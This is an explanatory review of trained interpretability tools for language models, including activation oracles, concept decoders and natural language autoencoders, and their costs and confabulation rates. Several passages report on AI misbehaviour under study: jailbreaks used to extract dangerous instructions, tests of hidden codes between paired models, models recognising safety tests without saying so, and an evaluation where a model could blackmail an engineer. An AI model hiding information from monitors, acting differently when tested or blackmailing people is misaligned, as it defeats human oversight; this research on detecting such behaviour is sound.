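The explainers discussed so far receive a fixed set of texts. An interpretability agent can instead choose new inputs, observe the activations and revise its description. Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues presented one such agent, MAIA, in 2024. According to Paulo and colleagues, it runs repeated experiments to find the best descriptions of neurons in vision models.

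With the deadline neuron, an agent could try "The battle took place on 3 May", find that the neuron stays inactive, and narrow the description from "dates" to "deadlines". The agent would look for errors where they are likely instead of relying on a random sample to reveal them. OpenAI found that descriptions scored higher when GPT-4 used a simple version of this method, thinking of possible counterexamples and revising its descriptions based on the neuron's activations on them.

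Each additional experiment takes more compute. Choi and colleagues considered such repeated exchanges too expensive for a whole model, so they generated many descriptions at once and kept the best. However, the gains from more candidates diminish quickly, and the simulator can only catch errors that affect its 25 scoring texts. If an agent cost ten times as much per neuron as Transluce's method, describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost about $211,000, but describing 100 neurons in a suspected circuit would cost only $46.

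## Explainers trained on questions with known answers

Automated description methods collect texts, propose a description and test it separately for each neuron or feature. A trained explainer moves most of this work into training. Researchers fine-tune a language model on activations paired with questions and correct answers, and can then ask it about new activations. Correct answers for training are hard to find because nobody can tell what an activation means by looking at it.

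### LatentQA

Some researchers first tried this without training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert an activation into a language model and prompt the model to put it into words. Models don't normally receive such input, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this mismatch as a problem that is inherent in these methods and that fine-tuning addresses.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built a training set from control prompts, which give the target model a persona or a constraint, such as talking like a pirate. They saved the model's activations and had another language model write questions about each prompt, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", along with the answers. The explainer receives the activations and the question but not the prompt, and fine-tuning makes the right answer more likely. Some of the activations come only from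 the user's message, which follows the control prompt, so the explainer has to rely on whatever information about the prompt the target model carried forward.

The answers follow from the control prompt, but a particular activation may not contain them. The conference version of *LatentQA* accordingly describes the dataset as "pseudo-labeled". If the pirate instruction left no trace in an activation, training would still reward the answer "like a pirate", and the explainer would learn to guess. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspect that the answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations and that the dataset may therefore encourage guessing and vague replies.

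### Activation oracles

Early explainers of this kind handled narrow tasks, such as describing SAE features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted one that could answer any question about a target model's activations, and called it an activation oracle. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation h at each placeholder to

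h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the target model's activation and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 50), then h has length 5 and h′ is (3, 9). Because of this norm-matching, the oracle can take vectors of very different sizes, including differences between two activations. The formula also discards the size of v, since (0, 0.5) would give the same h′ as (0, 50). An oracle that receives the difference between two models' activations therefore can't tell from that vector whether the models differ greatly or hardly at all.

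Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on three tasks:

- **Questions about system prompts.** These come from the LatentQA dataset. A system prompt is the set of instructions at the start of a conversation.
- **Classification.** The researchers turned seven existing datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- **Context prediction.** The oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The text itself supplies the answer, so any collection of documents can provide more examples.

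The full training mixture had about 1 million examples, or 65 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each oracle. This took 10 hours on an H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. By comparison, the estimate for a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was 3,844 H100 hours.

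One oracle can also serve many versions of its target model, which spreads the work of training it over more uses. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles using activations from the original models only, then applied them to copies that the team or others had fine-tuned to hide a secret or to hold new facts. The oracles recovered some of this information without further training.

Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the oracles, points out that an oracle must generate several tokens to answer one question. This takes more compute than the target model needed to produce the activation being explained, while a linear probe or an SAE takes almost none.

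### More data and better data

To find out what the training data contributed, Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained model with oracles trained on the system-prompt questions alone, on those questions plus classification, and on all three tasks. Training on all three did best in ten of the twelve combinations of a model and a test unlike the training tasks, and was within error of the best in the other two. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions was also less dependable. On one task, its accuracy was 91% with the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) but 65% with the second best.

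Adding tasks increases both the variety and the number of examples, so the team tested the two effects separately on Qwen3-8B. They trained one oracle on 400,000 examples from the first two tasks and another on 400,000 examples from all three, 60% of them for context prediction. The second did better on most measures, although it had far fewer examples with a question and a labelled answer. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

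Both variety and quantity therefore help, at least up to a million examples on one small model, but there are too few data points to tell how far the gains continue. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the scores for all the training mixtures were within the margin of error of one another on a test about fictional people. Anthropic nevertheless takes the overall trend as a sign that more training could bring predictable improvements.

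The basic recipe transfers to other models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained the same way, identified languages with 92.5% accuracy and news topics with 85.3%, and distinguished singular from plural with 84.1%. None of these tasks was in its training data, and guessing would score 50%. But all three properties are obvious from the text, so the results are weak evidence that an oracle can report what the target model is reasoning about.

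Bauer and colleagues changed the oracle's training data while keeping the amount of training fixed at 50 million tokens. They replaced the LatentQA questions with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split a target model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. This alone raised the average score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Adding activations from five neighbouring layers, context prediction on the target model's own writing and stronger injection raised it to 0.435.

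They call the gains in capability marginal, though the answers became noticeably more specific. The new questions also keep part of the old problem, because the second half of the reasoning shows what the model wrote later, which may not have been determined yet at the point where the activations come from.

Bauer and colleagues also give two reasons for caution about scaling. The loss on context prediction falls very reliably with more training, but the oracle may only be learning surface patterns in text, which would not improve its answers to other questions. And the oracles they trained for particular tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. So far, an oracle's advantage over a probe seems to be that it can answer a wider range of questions, rather than that it can extract more information.

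### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle's answer comes with no visible grounds. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) at Transluce divided the explainer into two parts to provide some. An encoder compresses each activation a into a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which is a language model, answers questions from these lists alone:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

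The encoder scores and selects concepts as a TopK SAE does, but the resulting vector, a′, goes into the decoder instead of being compared with the original activation. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and kept 16 at each token.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut web text into 48-token passages. The target model processes the first 32 tokens, the encoder takes the activations from the last 16 of those, and the decoder predicts the 16 that follow. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as their marital status. The dataset includes only dialogues in which the target model's answers to several questions are consistent with that assumption, so the correct answers depend on the model's behaviour as well as on the text.

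The bottleneck should help faithfulness because the encoder never receives the question and so can't choose concepts to support an expected answer. It also means that the decoder, which doesn't receive the activation, can learn about the target model only through the listed concepts, and people can inspect those. If the decoder reports that the model is worried about a lawsuit and none of the active concepts has to do with law, the decoder probably made it up.

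Huang and colleagues tried this kind of check on two surprising answers. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal or formal contexts. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it would fit many prompts. The match also doesn't show that legal concerns caused the refusals.

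The second case is stronger because an intervention, rather than only a matching description, supports the decoder's answer. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked what else Llama was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

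Such checks depend on how well people can understand the concepts. When the decoder had to tell whether the target model assumed a user was male, the relevant concepts included ones described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could evidently use them, but a person who read only the descriptions might not see why. There are also many entries to check, since 16 concepts at each token makes 800 for a 50-token message.

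Huang and colleagues measured how the method changed as they increased the first stage of training from 18 million to 144 million tokens:

- **Prediction.** The decoder became steadily better at predicting the text.
- **Concepts.** Without a correction, nearly a third of the concepts had stopped activating by 72 million tokens. An extra loss term kept over 90% of them active. With it, the concepts' description scores and their coverage of user attributes improved at first but levelled off at around 100 million tokens.
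- **Answers.** On user attributes absent from training, the decoder did much worse than a LatentQA explainer at first but caught up at 36 million tokens, although the LatentQA explainer could use the whole activation.

Better prediction therefore did not keep making the concepts easier to interpret. Ordinary SAEs with 50 active features started behind the new encoder but overtook it with more data. The training objective may be the cause, because SAEs that the researchers trained to preserve the model's predictions also levelled off. Huang and colleagues suggest that such objectives may be too easy to satisfy.

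The bottleneck also discards information that some answers need. In one test, Huang and colleagues used known tricks to get dangerous instructions out of Llama and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. When the trick presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful request in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. With a more complicated trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though the decoder had never received whole activations in training. Without the bottleneck, it also outperformed a LatentQA explainer with the same architecture and training data, so training with the bottleneck seems to have made the decoder better at reading activations.

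### Learning from the results of experiments

Interpretability experiments can also supply correct answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues trained explainers on three kinds of result: which inputs activate a feature, how activation patching affects the output, and whether removing part of the input changes the answer. They wanted to know whether models have privileged access to their own internals, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it.

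For the first kind, the target model was Llama-3.1-8B and the correct answers were existing descriptions of its SAE features. After training on these features, the explainers also had to describe whole activations and the differences between pairs of activations. The table shows how well a simulator could predict real activations from the descriptions, measured as a correlation multiplied by 100.

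| Explainer | SAE features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target model) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five tries | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Description of the most similar training feature in the same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

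The target model explains its own activations far better than a model almost nine times its size does. It also learns from less data. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, it reached 71% of its final score on SAE features, measured by similarity to the existing descriptions. With the same amount of data, Qwen reached 35% of its own final score.

However, other models can have this access too. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, does equally well. The 70-billion-parameter model does much better when a trained layer first converts the target model's activations to resemble its own. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the explainer and target using similar vectors for similar things, which a good enough conversion could provide. Li and colleagues likewise found that explainers did better when their activations were more similar to the target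 model's.

In the patching task, the target model completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers insert activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes and what it becomes. When Qwen was the target, Qwen got both parts right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. When Llama was the target, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%.

These scores depend surprisingly little on the inserted activation. When Li and colleagues trained explainers without it, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2% on itself, so each did better without the activation than the other model did with it. A copy of the target model can presumably predict how the target will complete a sentence, which is a kind of privileged access that doesn't require reading an internal state.

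The evidence for privileged access is weaker when explainers predict the influence of inputs. Li and colleagues added a hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions, and the explainer had to predict what the target model would answer without it. Qwen was fully right about itself 62.7% of the time and about Llama 33.1% of the time. Llama was right about itself only 18.2% of the time, less than before training, and about Qwen 14.6% of the time. Llama's higher score on itself is some sign of privileged access, but Qwen's score on Llama shows that a more capable outsider can explain a model better than the model explains itself.

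An explainer can also learn mistakes made by the method that produced its training labels. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that a judge model had scored 0, and attributed only 27% of them to real failures of the explainer. They attributed most of the rest to faulty labels, inconsistent judging and features that are seldom active. In simulation, the explainer's descriptions scored 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the labels it was trained on. Training on many examples can average out random mistakes in the labels, but the explainer would still reproduce consistent ones. For example, if the labels always gave "dates" for features that are active only on deadlines, the explainer would give "dates" too.

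Patching results are less vulnerable because the experiment itself determines the correct answer. But the experiment may put the target model in a state it never enters in normal use. Li and colleagues, for example, averaged activations over a block of layers and inserted the average at every layer in the block, to get enough cases in which the output changed. Even an explainer that predicted the results perfectly might have learned only about that artificial state.

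### The case for end-to-end training

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote all three of the Transluce and Berkeley studies described above, calls the general approach "scalable end-to-end interpretability". He proposes that researchers choose a task that an assistant could do well only by learning something important about a network's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions or finding neurons that switch a behaviour on and off. They would then train the assistant on as much data as possible, and use a bottleneck or an added training objective to make what it has learned available to people.

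He presents this as a middle way between solving measurable safety problems with whatever works and trying to understand networks completely from the bottom up. In his view, the first approach neglects how networks combine simple parts into complex ones, and the second may be impossible. Training would reward the assistant for understanding the whole network, but people could judge it by answers they can check. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them rather than because they are the network's true parts. A better bottleneck might therefore express relations between concepts instead of listing them.

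Huang and colleagues claim that an assistant that succeeds at a verifiable task must have learned something true about the model's internal structure, so that "its competence implies understanding". This holds only if the task has no shortcuts. The patching explainers kept most of their accuracy without the activation, and context prediction may reward knowledge of ordinary text. Even an assistant that predicts every output correctly may not represent the steps the model took to produce those outputs.

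Anthropic raises a related worry, that oracles may be too expressive. Suppose a target model represents several facts about a user, but not that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from those facts and report it as something the target model represents. A linear probe is less capable of such inferences, so its success is better evidence that the information was already in the target model. Oracles also answer only the questions people think to ask, while an SAE can in principle reveal something unexpected. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) notes that oracles also give no measure of confidence with their answers.

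Karvonen and colleagues accept that their method cannot trace mechanisms or test them with targeted interventions. They also found that prompting alone works well enough for some practical problems, such as detecting when a model is making things up. Steinhardt would respond to the first point by training an assistant directly on interventions, as Li and colleagues did, so that it could make claims people can test.

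The reply does not cover every question people want to ask. Researchers can test whether swapping an activation changes an answer, but no experiment yet gives a reliable label for what a model believes or intends. An explainer trained on questions with known answers is most useful where the answers are unknown, but there users have to trust that what it learned still applies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this kind of generalisation among LatentQA's open technical problems.

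## Explainers trained to reconstruct activations

Unlike an activation oracle, which learns from questions with known answers, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns by having one model describe an activation and a second reconstruct the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models and used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The descriptions are easy to read and have led to discoveries, but many of their details are false.

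### From activation to text and back

The verbaliser, which writes the description, is a full copy of the target model. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, with the activation replacing one token's embedding (the vector that normally represents the token). It writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation, is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

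Without further training, a copy of the target model writes nonsense about an activation inserted in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started with supervised training, or a "warm start". They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

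Reinforcement learning follows. If h is an activation, z a description of it and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E is the average over activations and descriptions, and every activation has been scaled to length 1. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with the smallest errors more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to bring its guesses closer to the originals. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

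FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing that average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, its squared errors are 0.4 and 0.08. Their mean is 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52.

The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The gain was roughly linear in the log of training steps, so each doubling of steps added about the same amount.

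L doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, only that the reconstructor can turn it back into the right vector. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The warm start gives the verbaliser a readable style, and a penalty for drifting too far from its initial behaviour helps preserve it.

The verbaliser could also score well by copying the text that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copying, but a complete copy would not fit, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the texts were longer. Even a short quotation can allow a fairly good reconstruction, however. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. An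 NLA that received activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, and the longest run of tokens that its descriptions shared with the text averaged 11.2.

*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026), an interim report, presents much the same method, developed independently. Its verbaliser starts from LatentQA-style questions and the prediction of nearby tokens rather than from summaries. Chalnev found that the outputs were often plausible but "very lossy", and were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

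### Better reconstruction and more useful descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions become more informative as the FVE rises. They used five sets of questions whose answers they could expect the activation to contain, such as facts about a user that the context implies. Scores improved for all three Claude models, but some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% after the warm start to 86% on the classification questions. The remaining errors may occur because the activation lacks the information, the test is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words. A language model with the original text would probably do well on all five sets, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that such questions require one.

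Bazzani and Mossing devised harder tests. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. The activations seem to contain information that Qwen could not readily report. The benefit depends on the model, though, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen with the text alone.

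In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every score improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible way of solving a maths problem and less informative about a book's period. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may contribute little to reconstruction, so the verbaliser gradually replaces it with details that contribute more.

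Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar results when they fine-tuned versions of the Opus 4.6 verbaliser to answer questions, as an activation oracle does. All of them did better than a plain copy of Opus 4.6 given the same fine-tuning, but the version trained only with the warm start sometimes beat those trained with reinforcement learning. Training a copy to reproduce the preceding text before this fine-tuning often worked just as well and took less compute.

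### Tests for hidden codes

Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code that carries information a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions and measuring the FVE again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling the snippets lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE substantially. But these changes remove information as well as wording, so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code.

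*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. When a model outside the pair paraphrased an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2%, though word order also affects meaning in ordinary English. About one paraphrase in twenty moved the reconstruction more than 25%, and Denamganaï could not identify those paraphrases by reading them.

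A paraphrase test alone might miss some codes. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a red house" whenever the house is blue, and the reconstructor has learned to treat "red" as blue. "A crimson house" might still produce the right vector, although both descriptions are false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this general kind in small models trained on synthetic texts, where the correct description of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction depended on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor relied on that wording much less but still relied on the true claims, so the code was specific to the original verbaliser and reconstructor. Nobody has shown that the same happens in NLAs for full-sized models.

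### False claims in the descriptions

Confabulation is a more immediate problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and compare them with the text. The NLA made false claims at a substantial rate, and this rate stayed roughly flat over training. They found several patterns:

- **Themes and details.** Claims about a text's theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage did not name.
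- **Recurrence.** The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in descriptions of the earlier ones.
- **Effect on reconstruction.** Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

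The descriptions agreed well with the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the same activations, but those features are often too general to confirm a specific claim.

These checks compare the description with the text rather than the activation. The activation may have represented the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official chronicle, even though the passage didn't mention it. A claim may also be true of the text but not represented in the activation. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects cannot be checked against the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not extend their findings to them.

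Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reached less favourable conclusions in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, which examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the text. This standard is strict, because even a reasonable guess counts as unsupported if the text doesn't settle it. But some of the errors were inventions. For example, one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. One description correctly conveyed that the text was giving somebody's real name, but offered three different wrong names.

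Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three open models with Anthropic's recipe and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. Their measure of confabulation had a correlation of between 0.78 and 0.96 with the FVE, but it combines unsupported claims with writing defects. The writing of Anthropic's NLAs also got worse over training, so the two studies disagree only about the false claims. The studies used different models, texts and judges, any of which could explain the difference.

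The same descriptions were still informative. Using only a description from one of the released NLAs, a judge model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently get most of its details wrong and still contain enough correct information to identify a passage.

### Why the reconstructor misses single errors

Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a released Qwen NLA by replacing them one at a time with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements clearly affected the reconstruction. This figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the topic. Linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general topic, which suggests that the activations never contained many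 of the details. The verbaliser may be making up names and quotations that it cannot read from the activations.

Denamganaï used the reconstructor to choose between descriptions. When the alternatives came from other conversations, the right description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance with 35 conversations. A single false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

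Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found many unsupported claims, so some of these comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. This objection applies less to the comparison of angles, which shows how little changing any single word matters, whether the word is true or false.

Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in Anthropic's own deletion experiment, where false claims related to the topic helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. They argue that if reconstruction measured truth, both kinds would be penalised equally. The difference is what one would expect if reconstruction rewards any wording that leads to the right region of activation space. True claims do better on average because they tend to lead there too.

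One remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge model that compared each claim with the text and with several continuations the target model might write. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions had fewer errors because they became vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event offering Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA with the extra reward mentioned a "likely university setting". Using the reward only for a final 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little loss of detail. However, Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the source text could make descriptions less faithful to what the activation contains.

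Their alternative, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstruction task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the best single guess doesn't improve. An ordinary NLA therefore gets no reward for this information. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation. But it still rewards descriptions for predicting the activation, so an unsupported claim can earn a reward.

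### Russian replies and an edited rhyme

An NLA can be useful despite these errors if people treat its descriptions as hypotheses and test them by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One reply was in Russian, and the only obvious cue was a mention of vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

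The early references made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that somebody had translated some training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Such examples would have taught the model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind, which confirmed the hypothesis independently of the NLA.

Researchers can also use NLAs to intervene on a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. In the description from the end of the first line, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers added a scaled-up copy of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. This worked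 about half the time. Opus stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", but some of the lines were incoherent.

The experiment shows that the edited text corresponds to a direction that affects the rhyme. But the edit contained the word "mouse", so adding the vector may simply have made that word more likely. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the choice of layer may partly explain the failure on Opus.

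In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, without naming the answer, and added the resulting vector at a single token. With this vector, Opus gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector may work like an added instruction, in which case the result would show that the state influences the choice but not that it is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

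### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are a poor guide to a model's ordinary behaviour if the model recognises them as tests, and it may do so without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had another model check them for references to a test. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one description contained such a reference.

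On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were counted as showing awareness of being tested. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. The plain-language summary, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. For real conversations on Claude.ai, the rate was below 1%. Two of 50 internal coding transcripts were also counted as showing awareness, but both were about designing evaluations.

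Nobody can observe directly whether a model recognises a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded as it should to changes that ought to affect this:

- **Steering.** They changed the model's activations to resemble those it has when a prompt says that it is being tested, or did the reverse. On all six evaluations in this experiment, the measure rose in the first case and fell in the second.
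- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations, turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a request from somebody in a lab, for example. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that represents artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to the same changes, so these results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

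Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the measure is not calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognises a test 20% of the time, and the rate depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If each token independently had a 0.6% chance of producing a reference to a test, 26% of transcripts would count as showing awareness with 50 tokens and 45% with 100. The measure can also miss clear cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, Opus stated its suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it, because the 50 tokens usually fell outside the relevant passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

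### What an NLA costs

They sampled 50 tokens because reading every one would take too much compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens of output, even though the target model may have written only a fraction of the transcript. Describing 50 activations takes about 25,000 tokens but leaves 99.5% of the transcript unread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and rule out reading every token while a large model is in training. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes might be practical for that purpose.

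Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Not counting the warm start, this is much less compute than the estimate for a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, although the transcoder covers every layer and the NLA only one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an NLA trained for one model can also describe activations from lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss of FVE.

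This one-off step is small enough that, in heavy use, writing the descriptions takes most of the compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce this by describing the average activation over a window of tokens. With 64-token windows, a 10,000-token transcript needs about 157 descriptions, or 79,000 tokens at the same description length, instead of 5 million.

How much information averaging loses depends on how widely that information is spread across tokens. When Qwen invented a fact, the descriptions were about equally likely to reveal the invention anywhere in the passage, and averaging over the passage made detection more likely. When researchers had trained a model to keep a word secret, the descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere, and wider windows made it harder to find. Training the NLA on averaged activations recovered some of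 this loss. Wide windows are therefore best suited to a first pass over a long transcript, and are most likely to miss something the model represents at only one or two tokens.

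## Whether a trained explainer reads the activation or guesses

An explainer can be right about a model without having learned the answer from the model's activations. Suppose an activation oracle reports that the target model thinks a user is Irish, and the user is Irish. The oracle may have used the activation to recover the user's words, which mentioned living in Cork. Recovering the input text in this way, instead of reporting what the model made of it, is called text inversion. Or the oracle may have recovered only the name Niamh and supplied the nationality from its own knowledge. The question can also give the answer away, since any oracle that tends to answer yes will be right when asked "Does the model think the user is Irish?"

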